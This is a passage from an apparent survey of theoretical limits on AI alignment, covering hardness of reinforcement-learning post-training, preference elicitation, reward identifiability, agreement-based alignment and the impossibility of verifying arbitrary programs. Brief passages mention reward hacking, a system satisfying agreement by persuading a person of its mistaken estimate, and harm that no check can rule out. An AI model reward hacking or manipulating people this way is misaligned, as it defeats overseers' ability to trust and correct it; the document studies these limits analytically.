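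Foster and colleagues also proved that no proper algorithm can match this performance, assuming the randomised exponential time hypothesis (rETH). Their reduction starts from the problem of assigning values to variables to satisfy as many conditions as possible, where each condition requires certain variables to have particular values. Each condition becomes a response, and an additional empty response reveals nothing about the reward. A policy π_θ gives almost all its probability to the empty response unless θ encodes an assignment that satisfies a large share of the conditions. A proper algorithm with a limited number of queries therefore gets the empty response to nearly all of them, unless it can solve the original problem. SpannerSampling can instead draw from the base model many times and skip the empty responses.

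The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026 also disproved rETH, which extends the hypothesis to randomised algorithms. A fast proper algorithm would still give a fast way to approximate the problem about conditions, but the belief that no such method exists now needs a different justification. The refutation does not affect the lower bound based on C.

Another way to reduce computation is to explore one token at a time. If the optimal policy doubles the base model's probability for each of 100 tokens, C for the whole response is 2^100, or about 10^30, while the ratio for each token is 2. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm whose computing time depends on the ratio per token. The algorithm requires the optimal policy's next-token probabilities to have the same simple form as π_θ, but a reward that is linear in the features does not guarantee this.

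### Computational-statistical gaps

A problem has a *computational-statistical gap* if a modest amount of data determines a good answer but no efficient algorithm can find it. A standard example is *learning parities with noise*. Someone secretly picks a subset of 100 positions. Each data point is a random string of 100 bits and a report of whether the chosen positions contain an odd number of ones, which is wrong 40% of the time. About 15,000 data points are enough to identify the subset, because the right one agrees with about 60% of the reports and the others with about half. But there are about 10^30 subsets to check, and cryptographers assume that no polynomial-time method exists. Without the noise, linear algebra would solve the problem quickly.

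In *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning*, Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2022) proved the first gap between the data and the computing time needed for reinforcement learning when values are weighted sums of known features. In their setting, the state is visible, transitions are deterministic, and there are only two or three actions. The value of the best policy is linear in d features of the state, and so is the value of taking any action and then following that policy. Earlier work had shown that a number of samples polynomial in d is enough to find a near-optimal policy, but Kane and colleagues proved that no randomised algorithm can find one in polynomial time unless NP = RP.

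The proof turns a 3-SAT formula with at most one solution into a decision process. Each state is an assignment of true and false to the variables. The agent sees a condition that the assignment breaks, and each of its three actions flips one of the three variables in that condition. At least one flip brings the assignment closer to the solution, but the agent cannot tell which. If only one flip is right each time, choosing at random gets 20 in a row right about once in 3.5 billion attempts. Reaching the solution earns a large reward. If time runs out first, the chance of a reward is so small that a polynomial-time learner would almost certainly never see one.

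A learner with unlimited computing time needs very little data. If it has access to a simulator, it can choose an assignment that satisfies every condition it has seen and visit that state. It then either has the solution or learns a new condition. With 500 conditions, it needs at most 501 visits, but choosing each assignment means solving another 3-SAT problem.

The result depends on which policies have linear values. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability* (Karimi and Tan, 2025) studies *partial q^π-realizability*, where q^π is the expected total reward from taking an action and then following policy π. This condition requires q^π to be linear in known features for every policy in a chosen set, but not necessarily for others. One of the paper's sets contains *greedy* policies, which score each action and take the one with the highest score.

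| Policies with linear values | Other conditions | Finding a near-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| The best policy | Certain outcomes, noisy rewards | No polynomial-time algorithm unless NP = RP |
| The best policy | Certain outcomes, exact rewards | Polynomial time |
| Every policy in a set of greedy policies | Access to a simulator, error of at most 0.05 relative to the best policy in the set | No polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP |
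| Every policy | Access to a simulator | Polynomial time |

*Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023) cites the earlier result in the second row and strengthens the result in the first row to an exponential lower bound. Karimi and Tan prove a similar bound for policies that choose actions at random according to their scores. Both bounds assumed rETH, which no longer supports them. The results in the table did not rely on rETH.

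*Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026) gives an algorithm that learns efficiently without a simulator when every policy has a linear value function and actions have deterministic outcomes.

### When exploring is harder than predicting

Neural networks often learn to predict well even though theory cannot guarantee it, so a hardness result that relies only on prediction being hard may have little bearing on practice. In *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024) asked whether reinforcement learning would remain hard if prediction were easy. They used *block MDPs*, in which an agent receives detailed observations of a simple underlying state. For example, each camera image might contain enough information to identify which of five rooms a robot is in, but the robot has to learn which images correspond to which room.

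Assuming a version of the learning parities with noise problem is hard, there are block MDPs in which learning to reach all the underlying states takes longer than learning to predict labels from observations, by more than any chosen polynomial factor. In a simplified version of the construction, each observation contains a faint clue about the state, masked by a secret parity. A predictor can compare the clue with a label, but an explorer has no labels and must compare two clues, which compounds the noise. If each clue is right 51% of the time, the comparison is right only 50.02% of the time.

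According to a second theorem, some block MDPs have no efficient learning algorithm even if the learner has an accurate solver for prediction problems and the solver's running time is not counted. The theorem assumes that certain encryption-like functions are secure. The obstacle is that the learner cannot work out which labels would be useful to predict. This difficulty disappears if there is only one decision, if actions have deterministic outcomes, or if the learner receives data that already cover the states any policy might reach.

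### Does pretraining supply the missing coverage?

That last exception is close to the usual defense of language models against hardness results. The hard instances hide the solution from the learner, whereas a pretrained model has already learned from a great deal of human writing. If the base model assigns reasonable probability to good responses, C is modest and SpannerSampling is efficient.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) provide theoretical support for this reply in *The Coverage Principle*. They prove that training a model to predict the next token tends to give it good coverage of the responses in its training data, and that coverage can improve faster than the usual measure of prediction error. They also prove that coverage determines whether *Best-of-N* works. This method draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. But they assume the training data already include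 good responses to the task with reasonable probability. They add that their measure of coverage generally cannot be estimated, because it depends on the unknown distribution behind the data.

In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) analyse a simplified language model with and without coverage. If the base model assigns probability α to the correct response, the number of reward queries needed grows roughly as 1/α. Without coverage, this number can grow exponentially with the length of the response when the reward depends only on the finished answer. Feedback after every token can remove this exponential growth. Similarly, guessing a 20-digit code takes up to 10^20 attempts if the only feedback is whether the whole code is right, but at most 200 if each digit is checked separately.

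Experiments show a similar pattern. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce an exact film quotation, rewarding them only for success. A model that initially produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time learned it after a plateau of 40 training steps. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% failed entirely. The two models differed in other ways too, but success also depended on the starting probability when the researchers raised or lowered it within the same model. Partial credit for coming close could teach behaviour that the base model almost never produced, but the researchers had to know the target string to give that credit.

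Foster and colleagues cite studies that found good coverage in existing models for tasks of interest. Whether coverage is also good for alignment targets has to be tested separately. It probably is for ordinary requests, since human writing contains many examples of helpful and considerate replies. A developer could check by drawing many responses to each prompt from the base model and counting how many the target rewards.

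The prompts would have to include the unusual situations where a mistake matters most, because C depends on the worst prompt, not the average one. The probability of a rare good response is also hard to measure. If 1,000 draws contain no good responses, the developer can be 95% confident that the probability is below 0.3%, but cannot tell whether it is one in ten thousand or one in a billion.

Long tasks need a separate test. If a model behaves well on each of 100 steps with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it completes the task without a lapse about once in 38,000 attempts on average. Someone who could judge each step as it happened and redraw the bad ones would need only about 111 single-step draws on average.

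All of these tests require a way to recognise a good response, which is a separate issue from how many human comparisons it takes to learn a reward function. In mathematics, a proof checker can do this. For an alignment target, the developer may have only a learned reward model, and good coverage of the responses it scores highly may not mean good coverage of the responses people want.

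## How many questions and messages it takes to learn what people want

Developers train reward models on people's answers, usually choices between two responses. People can give only a limited number of answers, and a faster computer doesn't reduce the information those answers have to supply. Counting arguments establish the minimum number of answers any method needs.

### Ranking a list of options

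In the worst case, a yes-or-no answer rules out at most half of the remaining possibilities. There are m! ways to rank m options, so learning a person's ranking takes at least log₂(m!) answers, which is 22 for 10 options and 62 for 20. An assistant can come close to this minimum by asking which of two options the person prefers. If it inserts each new option into a sorted list by repeatedly comparing it with the middle option in the remaining range, it needs at most 25 comparisons for 10 options and 69 for 20.

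An assistant that needs to learn only the person's favourite option can stop asking much sooner. If the person already knows their favourite, four yes-or-no answers are enough to identify it among 10 options, and five are enough among 20.

Patterns in preferences can also reduce the number of questions. Suppose the options are thermostat settings, and the person likes a setting less the further it is above or below their favourite. Economists call such preferences *single-peaked*. The least-liked setting must be either the hottest or the coldest, so one question comparing those two identifies it. The assistant can remove that setting and repeat, which gives the full ranking after 9 questions for 10 settings and 19 for 20.

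### Combining many people's preferences

A system that serves many people has to combine their preferences, as an election does. De Panafieu, Durand and Lang (2026), in *The Communication Complexity of Instant-Runoff Voting*, define the communication complexity of a voting rule as the number of bits that voters must send in the worst case, under the best possible procedure. Conitzer and Sandholm worked out most of the known values in 2005. One of the rules they studied, Borda, gives candidates more points the higher voters rank them. With n voters and m candidates, it needs Ω(nm log m) bits, meaning at least a constant times nm log m. The same bound holds for Copeland and ranked pairs, which compare candidates two at a time. Under these rules, voters have to reveal essentially their whole rankings.

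| Voting rule | Bits grow in proportion to | 1,000 voters and 20 candidates, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality (most first choices wins) | n log m | 4,300 |
| Instant-runoff, single-peaked preferences | n log m | 4,300 |
| Instant-runoff, any preferences | n (log m)² | 19,000 |
| Bucklin (first candidate to be in a majority's top k, as k grows) | nm | 20,000 |
| Borda, Copeland, ranked pairs | nm log m | 86,000 |

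Conitzer and Sandholm proved their lower bounds with *fooling sets*. A fooling set is a collection of possible elections with the same winner, in which mixing the ballots of any two elections can produce a different winner. If voters sent the same messages in two of these elections, each voter would send those messages with either ballot. The mixed election would then produce the same messages, and the procedure would choose the wrong winner. Each election in the set therefore needs its own sequence of messages, so a set of 2^b elections requires at least b bits.

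Instant-runoff voting repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices. The organiser can ask each voter for a favourite, then return only to voters whose favourite has just been eliminated. With r candidates left, the weakest has at most n/r supporters, so the average voter answers at most about ln m follow-up questions. Each answer takes up to log m bits, which gives the n (log m)² in the table. De Panafieu and colleagues proved that no procedure can improve on this by more than a constant factor. With single-peaked preferences, a voter's next favourite must be one of the eliminated candidate's two neighbours, so each follow-up takes only one bit.

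An organiser who can accept some error needs fewer answers. *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017) bounds the number of randomly chosen voters needed to find the winner. If voters split 55 to 45 between two options, about 270 of them are enough for 95% reliability, the same number as the household assistant's mornings, whether there are ten thousand voters or ten million. The organiser can also accept a winner whose total value to voters may be as little as 1/d of the best option's. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021) reports that with m options, each voter then needs to send about m/d bits, or about m/d³ if the organiser can randomise the questions. With 1,000 options and d = 5, that is about 200 bits without randomising and 8 bits with it, ignoring logarithmic factors.

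*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) studies decisions that need every stakeholder's approval, where stakeholders can only accept or reject a proposed way of deploying an AI system. A proposal can be a mixture, such as sending 90% of traffic to one model and 10% to another. In one example, each of three options is unacceptable to somebody, but everyone accepts a mixture of 25%, 60% and 15%. The paper's algorithm works out a stakeholder's exact requirement only when that stakeholder rejects the current proposal. For 100 stakeholders, 10 options and values in steps of 0.01, it needs about 17,000 questions, ignoring constant factors, while the paper's lower bound is about 150.

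### Options that combine many features

Suppose an assistant is furnishing a room and can include or leave out each of k items, so there are 2^k possible rooms. With 10 items there are 1,024 rooms, and ranking them takes at least 8,770 yes-or-no answers. With 20 items there are about a million rooms, and ranking them takes at least 19 million answers. If the value of a room is the sum of the values of its items, k numbers describe the person's preferences completely. But a desk may be worth little without a chair, and in general each combination could have its own value.

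The assistant may not need the full ranking. In *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning*, Blum, Jackson and colleagues (2004) compared learning someone's preferences with finding a good option for them. Choo and colleagues explain that elicitation aims to produce the best example, which doesn't require reconstructing everything each person wants. If a person can describe their favourite room, the assistant needs only k answers, one for each of the k items. But if they can only accept or reject complete rooms, and would accept just one, then with 20 items the assistant may have to propose about a million rooms.

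When two people are dividing the items, finding a single good decision can take just as much communication. Nisan and Segal (2006) proved this in *The Communication Requirements of Efficient Allocations and Supporting Prices*. Suppose two housemates are dividing 20 items. To the first, any set of fewer than 10 items is worth 0 and any set of more than 10 is worth 1. Each of the 184,756 possible sets of exactly 10 is worth either 0 or 1, with no pattern. A set is worth 1 to the second housemate exactly when the remaining items are worth 0 to the first, so every division has a total value of 1. If one housemate's tastes came from a different pair constructed this way, some division would be worth 1 to each of them, for a total of 2.

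These pairs of tastes form a fooling set with 2^184,756 members. The housemates must therefore exchange at least 184,756 bits in the worst case to determine whether some division satisfies them both. Finding the best division takes at least 184,754 bits, because each housemate could then use one more bit to report whether it satisfies them. With 50 items, the minimum is about 10^14 bits.

Real tastes are rarely so irregular. Most people who want a desk also want a chair, and an assistant that knows this can skip many questions. The theorem shows that when tastes have no such pattern, no method of asking questions can make up for the lack of one.

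### Learning a reward function from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually relies on comparisons, because people find it easier to choose between two results than to score each one. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, proved that a polynomial number of comparisons is enough under certain conditions. They assume that a person prefers option 1 to option 2 with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards and σ is a known, increasing function, commonly the logistic curve σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

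Their method sits between an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and the people giving feedback. It keeps a set of all the reward functions that fit the answers so far. When the algorithm needs the reward for an action in some state, the method checks whether the functions in the set give roughly the same value. If they do, it uses that value. Otherwise, it has people compare the action with a fixed reference many times and uses their answers to narrow down the set.

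For an MDP with S states, A actions and H decisions, learning a policy within ε of the optimum takes on the order of

H²S²A² / (α²ε²)

comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here α is the smallest slope of σ over the relevant range of reward differences. With 100 states, 10 actions, 10 decisions, ε = 0.1 and α = 0.25, this is about 1.6 × 10^11 before constants. At one answer a second, that would take about 5,000 years.

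This upper bound is probably far above the true requirement. There are only 1,000 state-action pairs, and comparing each with a reference about 160,000 times would determine its reward to within about 0.01. That comes to 160 million comparisons, ignoring constant factors, which is a thousand times fewer than the bound, though some states could be hard to reach.

The value α = 0.25 is also a best case, because the logistic curve has that slope only where the two options are equally good. For options whose rewards differ by 1, the slope is 0.197. For whole sequences of actions whose total rewards differ by 10, it is 0.000045, and 1/α² rises from 16 to about 490 million. People choose the better option 99.995% of the time when its advantage is 10 points and 99.998% of the time when it is 11, so telling those two advantages apart takes a huge number of answers.

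Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, find the same exponential growth when people compare whole sequences. They avoid it by asking people to compare single actions. The number of comparisons needed then depends on how much one action can change the total reward, which may be far less than the total.

The number of comparisons falls further if the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, because d² then replaces S²A² in the bound of Wang and colleagues. With 20 features, the example needs about 64 million comparisons before constants, or two years at one a second. Zhan and colleagues also show that a developer can collect all the behaviour first and then ask people about it in a single batch. The number of answers needed depends on the complexity of the reward function and the length of the task, but not on the complexity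 of the environment. The developer can reuse the recorded behaviour to learn other people's reward functions, as long as these depend on the same features.

### When no number of answers is enough

The bounds on comparisons rely on people making mistakes at a known rate. Wang and colleagues prove that if people always choose the better option, even unlimited comparisons may not reveal the best policy. Suppose an owner likes a thorough tidy best, a light tidy second and a broken lamp least. The assistant can safely do a light tidy, or it can attempt a thorough one, which succeeds 30% of the time and otherwise breaks the lamp. If a thorough tidy is worth 1 and a broken lamp 0, the attempt is worth 0.3 on average. An owner who always chooses the better result reveals only the order of the three. A light tidy could be worth 0.2 or 0.4, so the assistant can't tell whether the attempt is better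 than a light tidy.

The owner's mistakes can be used to infer how close two values are only if we know how the error rate depends on the difference in value. Suppose the owner prefers a light tidy to a broken lamp 60% of the time, a thorough tidy to a light one 80% of the time, and a thorough tidy to a broken lamp 90% of the time. Let a broken lamp have value 0 and a thorough tidy value 1, and let σ(d) be the probability that the owner chooses the better outcome when the values differ by d. The answers fit a value of 0.2 for a light tidy if σ(0.2) = 0.6 and σ(0.8) = 0.8, but they fit a value of 0.4 equally well if σ(0.4) = 0.6 and σ(0.6) = 0.8. Both versions of σ can rise steadily to σ(1) = 0.9, so more answers of this kind can't determine which value is correct.

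The assistant can instead ask whether the owner would prefer a light tidy or a given chance of a thorough one, as in the mixtures of Choo and colleagues. By adjusting that chance and asking again, it can find the value of a light tidy to within 0.01 in seven answers. This assumes the owner weighs risks by their expected value and answers consistently.

*Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), raises the more basic problem that different preferences can produce the same behaviour. Suppose an owner tidies their desk every evening. They may want a tidy desk and be good at getting one. They may want an untidy desk and reliably do the opposite of what would produce one. Or they may have no preference and tidy out of habit. All three explanations can predict the same behaviour in every possible situation, so observing the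 owner for longer can't show which is correct. The noisy choices used in assistance games have the same ambiguity. In a single choice, someone with β = 2 and rewards of 1 and 0.5 behaves exactly like someone with β = −2 and rewards of −1 and −0.5.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not help either. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are almost as simple as the simplest possible one, because each needs only a description of the behaviour and a short instruction such as "ignore the reward". A realistic account of someone's preferences and mistakes is probably longer. The assistant therefore needs an assumption that behaviour alone can't test, such as that people who say they regret an action probably made a mistake. People routinely make such assumptions about one another, so the theorem doesn't make preferences unknowable. But a developer has to supply the assumption,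 and more data won't correct it if it is wrong.

Some ambiguity about the reward function is harmless, because different reward functions can have the same best policies. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out which reward functions each type of data cannot distinguish. It also shows that harmless ambiguity can become harmful when the environment changes. Suppose dusting a shelf breaks a vase 10% of the time. A penalty of 10 for breaking the vase and a penalty of 1 for dusting are then the same on average, so they lead to the same behaviour. If a clumsier robot breaks the vase half the time, the average penalty for dusting is 5 under the first rule but still 1 under the second. A robot that had learned the second rule might then dust when it shouldn't.

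People may also be unable to express everything they value. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) models feedback in two stages, in which people compress their values into judgments and then express those judgments as answers. More answers can reveal the judgments more precisely, but they can't recover information lost in the first stage. Suppose there are 2^20 equally likely sets of values, and a person's judgments preserve at most 10 bits of information about which set is theirs. Fano's inequality, a standard result, then implies that any method of identifying the set fails at least 45% of the time, however many answers it collects. Identifying the exact set may be unnecessary, though, if many sets call for the same actions.

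### How much information a safe reward function needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a designer must supply for a very capable agent to be safe. The agent knows its environment and maximises a proxy reward, which only approximates the designer's true reward. Both rewards depend only on the final outcome. Marklund and colleagues prove that the number of bits of information the proxy contains about the true reward must be at least

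(1/p) × KL(v, u).

Here v is the lowest acceptable true reward, and u is slightly above the average true reward the agent would earn by maximising an unrelated proxy. KL(v, u) is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities v and u. Each outcome has some chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about, and p is the largest of these chances.

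If v = 0.5 and u = 0.01, the divergence is about 2.3 bits. If no outcome is achievable with a probability above one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. The factor 1/p arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes the agent will be able to achieve, so the proxy must rank outcomes well in roughly a million different cases.

This bound assumes that learning the reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of any other. Marklund and colleagues relax it by letting groups of outcomes share a reward, but rewards are still independent across groups. Human preferences have far more structure than that, since "nobody gets hurt" is a short rule that covers an enormous number of outcomes. The bound also falls to about 2.3 bits if the agent can almost always achieve one particular group of outcomes, such as leaving everything as it is. Marklund and colleagues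 argue that such groups will remain hard to achieve in practice, but don't measure this for a real system.

They also prove that even a very small amount of information can be useful if the agent optimises less strongly. Under mild conditions, for any amount of information above zero, some proxy improves on an uninformed policy when a KL penalty, like the one used in fine-tuning, keeps the agent close to that policy.

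### Alignment as agreement

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, models alignment as a conversation. It takes place between N agents, some of them people and some AI systems, who discuss M objectives. Objective j assigns a value f_j between 0 and 1 to each of D possible states. Each agent starts with its own probabilities for the states and some private information. The agents exchange messages and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule until, for every objective and every pair of agents i and k,

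Pr(|E_i[f_j] − E_k[f_j]| ≤ ε) > 1 − δ.

E_i[f_j] is the value agent i expects objective j to have, given everything the agent knows. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two Bayesian agents who start with the same beliefs cannot knowingly disagree. Nayebi's model extends this theorem and allows the agents to start with different beliefs.

By the main lower bound, any procedure must exchange Ω(MN² log(1/ε)) bits for some objectives and beliefs, even if the agents have unlimited computing power. With M = 1,000 objectives, N = 10 agents and ε = 0.01, that is about 660,000 bits, ignoring constant factors. That is a lot of yes-or-no questions to ask people, but only 83 kilobytes of data. With M = 2^50 objectives, the figure is about 7.5 × 10^17 bits, or 94,000 terabytes.

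The proof gives each agent a private random number and makes each objective depend on the sum of these numbers. If one agent sends another t bits about its number, the probability that they agree to within ε is at most 2ε × 2^t. At ε = 0.01, five bits give at most a 64% chance of agreement, so reaching 95% takes at least six. The proof then adds up the required bits over all pairs of agents and all objectives.

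Adding over pairs appears to overstate the number of bits needed, because one message can serve several pairs. Each agent could round its number to about log₂(N/ε) bits and send it to a coordinator, which could send the total back to everyone. That takes about 2N log₂(N/ε) bits per objective, which grows more slowly than N² log(1/ε). For 10 agents and 1,000 objectives, the total is about 200,000 bits. Adding over the M objectives does not overstate the total, since the numbers for different objectives are unrelated. With 2^50 objectives, the coordinator's method would still need more than 10^17 bits.

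### Bounds that grow with the number of states

The main bound does not depend on D, the number of states, but Nayebi proves two others that do. One holds when each bit of a message changes the relative likelihood of any two states by at most a constant factor, and the agents use a particular method to reconcile their starting beliefs. It is Ω(MN²(Dν + log(1/ε))), where ν measures how far apart those beliefs are. With a million states and ν = 0.1, the example with 1,000 objectives needs about 10^10 bits, ignoring constant factors. This bound also adds up the bits needed over pairs of agents.

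The other bound concerns agents with limited computing power, which learn about one another's beliefs by drawing samples. If two agents' beliefs differ only about an event with probability e^(−D), where D is the number of states, finding the difference takes on the order of e^D samples. For 50 states, that is about 5 × 10^21. Nayebi concludes that reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in ways people did not intend, is inevitable in large state spaces. The theorem is narrower than that, since it covers one family of sampling methods and an extremely rare event, which changes expected values negligibly unless it actually happens. It does support Nayebi's advice to concentrate checks on situations where mistakes would be most dangerous.

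Nayebi also gives a procedure that always reaches agreement. The agents take turns announcing their expected values. As long as they disagree, some announcement will eventually surprise one of them and narrow down the states it considers possible. After enough surprises, the agents can construct a shared set of starting beliefs, and an earlier procedure by Scott Aaronson completes the agreement. The number of messages is at most on the order of

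MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

Nayebi describes the upper and lower bounds as closely matching, up to polynomial terms, but those terms can be very large. With 1,000 objectives, 10 agents, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the second term of the upper bound alone is 4 × 10^22 messages, so the number of messages needed could lie anywhere in a wide range. For agents with limited computing power, Nayebi calculates a bound of about 10^(10^13) steps, even with two agents who start with the same beliefs and accept errors of one half. Because this is also an upper bound, it shows that the procedure is impractical but doesn't rule out a practical way to reach agreement.

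### Cheap information from pretraining, and smaller targets

The lower bound applies wherever the bits come from, including pretraining. One could object that language models have already learned most of what they need to know about human values from their training data, so people would need to supply only a short pointer to the right part of that knowledge. Nayebi replies that such a pointer is a compressed index into a large set of possibilities, and that pretraining must already have supplied the information needed to construct it.

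Both points can be true, because the theorem concerns the number of bits, regardless of how hard they are to obtain. A training set of 30 trillion tokens contains at most about 5 × 10^14 bits, if each token carries 16. That is far more than the 660,000 bits in the example with 1,000 objectives, but about 1,600 times less than the 7.5 × 10^17 for 2^50 objectives. Pretraining could therefore make a moderately complicated target easy to learn, provided the text contains the right information. It couldn't supply a separate, unpredictable value for each of 2^50 objectives. It also couldn't remove the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, since text is also a form of human behaviour.

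Nayebi's own proposal is to choose a smaller target. One candidate is *corrigibility*, which means that a system lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, divides it into five objectives, in order of priority:

1. Defer to people.
2. Keep the off switch accessible.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid large side effects.
5. Do the assigned task.

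The system may never sacrifice a higher objective for a lower one. Nayebi proves that an optimal agent with these objectives is corrigible in a game where a person can switch it off. The probability of a safety violation is still bounded if the system makes small errors in learning the objectives and in planning. With M = 5, N = 10 and ε = 0.01, the agreement bound falls to about 3,300 bits.

A small set of objectives is not necessarily simple, because each objective must still give the right answer in all D states. "Avoid large side effects" could require as much detail as a long list of separate values. A strict order of priority is also difficult to use when outcomes are uncertain. If almost every action slightly changes the chance that the off switch stays accessible, the second objective will determine almost every choice and the task will hardly matter. Nayebi answers that the safety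 objectives test only the system's next step and do not require long-range predictions. This helps if a single step shows whether an action is safe.

M also depends on how the designer divides up the target. Suppose two agents need to agree only on the average of 1,000 objectives. One agent can calculate its contribution to the average and send it to the other in about seven bits. But they could agree on the average to within 0.01 while disagreeing completely about ten of the objectives. The much larger bound applies when they must agree on every objective separately.

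### Does agreement amount to alignment?

An ε-aligned system earns within ε of the best achievable value, while Nayebi's condition requires agents only to expect similar values. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents can meet Nayebi's condition and still earn far less than the best achievable value. In a two-player version of the paper's example, each player receives a random number from 0 to 99, and together they must name the sum, dropping any hundreds. A correct answer earns 0.99 points, or 1 point if the answer is 0. Knowing only their own number, each player finds all 100 answers equally likely, so 0 is the best guess. Telling each other this reveals nothing about their numbers, so they agree completely but earn only 0.01 points on average. If one player sent the other their number,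 which takes seven bits, they could answer correctly every time.

Nayebi suggests that the model can cover decisions by making each objective record whether a particular action is the best one. In the example, both players give each of the 100 answers a 1% chance of being correct, so they meet the agreement condition in this version too, with ε = 0 for all 100 objectives, before exchanging any messages. They still choose the wrong answer 99% of the time. Agreement guarantees good decisions only when the players' shared estimates contain the information that the decision needs.

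Bedaywi and colleagues therefore look directly for conversations that lead to good decisions. If some conversation of c bits achieves a given average reward, their method finds, in polynomial time, a conversation of about 2^(O(c))/ε² bits whose average reward is within ε of that. The method works well when a short conversation is enough. But both players must know in advance how likely every combination of private information is and what reward each action would earn.

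In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, an earlier version of the agreement paper, Nayebi (2025) argues that the person in the model already has the preferences that the AI system needs to learn. If the person also knows enough about the situation to judge it correctly, an AI system that agrees with them will have accurate expectations. Agreement is therefore much more meaningful than in the number game. But the agreement condition treats all agents alike, so a system could also satisfy it by persuading the person to accept the system's mistaken estimate. The condition also doesn't require the system to act on what it has learned, so the system could predict exactly how much the person would dislike an action and take it anyway.

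Alignment can also require less communication than agreement. The household assistant's owner can tell it whether to tidy the desk, which takes one bit, so the assistant does not need to estimate the value of a tidy desk to within 0.01. For 1,000 such decisions, 1,000 bits would be enough, whereas one person and one assistant would need about 7,000 to agree on each value to within 0.01. The lower bound on agreement is therefore not a lower bound on alignment. With 2^50 unrelated decisions, however, even one bit for each would come to about 10^15 bits, more than any person could supply. The assistant would have to predict most of the answers from a pattern in what its owner wants.

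## Theorems on checking whether a given system is aligned

A system that knows what its owner wants may still not do it, so someone has to check how it behaves. Suppose the household assistant must never throw away a letter. Finding one letter it threw away proves that it breaks the rule, but proving that it keeps the rule requires showing that it would not throw one away in any situation it could face. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws the same contrast between mainstream AI research, which demonstrates what a system can do, and alignment research, which must demonstrate what a system cannot be made to do.

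A violation of a rule has a short certificate if someone can describe the situation briefly and work out the assistant's response quickly. Checking that the assistant never violates the rule is then a coNP problem. When that problem is coNP-complete, as it sometimes is, safe systems can't all have short certificates of safety unless NP = coNP, which few complexity theorists expect.

### Checking a policy can be as hard as finding one

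A rule about letters can be checked one action at a time, but checking optimality requires comparing a policy with every alternative. In a small MDP this is easy, because the stopping rule of policy iteration tests for optimality. For POMDPs, a short derivation from the planning theorems shows that checking can be as hard as planning.

Take any POMDP and any number v. Add a first decision, in which the decision-maker either accepts v points and stops, or declines and enters the POMDP. If V is the best value achievable in the POMDP, the best value in the new problem is the larger of v and V. The policy "accept" has value v, so

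"accept" is optimal if and only if V ≤ v.

A fast test of optimality would therefore quickly show whether the POMDP has a policy with value greater than v. With a finite horizon, deciding whether such a policy exists is PSPACE-complete, so checking optimality is PSPACE-hard. If the POMDP runs forever with discounted rewards, no algorithm can check optimality in every case.

Allowing near-optimal policies doesn't remove the difficulty. "Accept" is within ε of the optimum exactly when V ≤ v + ε, so lowering the offer by ε gives the same hard question. In the POMDPs of Lusena and colleagues, it is PSPACE-hard to decide whether the best value is above 9,990 or below 50. If the offer is 1,000 points, accepting is optimal when the best value is below 50 but earns only about a tenth of the best value when it is above 9,990. In these POMDPs, it is therefore PSPACE-hard even to distinguish an optimal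 policy from one that earns about a tenth of the best value.

The difficulty in this argument comes from not knowing how good the alternatives are, rather than from understanding the policy, which is a single action. There may also be no short certificate that a policy is suboptimal, because the better policy that would prove it may be too large to write down.

### Rice's theorem

The derivation assumes a known environment and a simple policy. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that checking is also impossible in general when the system can be any computer program. His theorem covers properties that depend only on the output, if any, that a program gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

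The proof is a reduction from the halting problem:

1. Suppose that a program that never answers lacks the property. If it has the property, use the opposite property instead.
2. Choose a program q that has the property.
3. Given any program M and input w, write a new program. On input y, it runs M on w, ignores the result, and then answers y as q would.
4. If M stops on w, the new program behaves exactly like q and has the property. If M never stops, the new program never answers and lacks it.

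An algorithm that detected the property would therefore reveal whether M stops on w, which no algorithm can do for every M and w. The theorem doesn't cover facts about the code itself, such as its length, which are easy to check.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) applied the same argument to harm. It describes a program that runs an arbitrary computation that cannot affect the outside world, then does something harmful. The program causes harm if and only if the computation stops, so no algorithm can decide for every program and input whether running the program will harm people. If a program does cause harm, a complete enough simulation would eventually show it, but no amount of harmless simulation proves safety in general.

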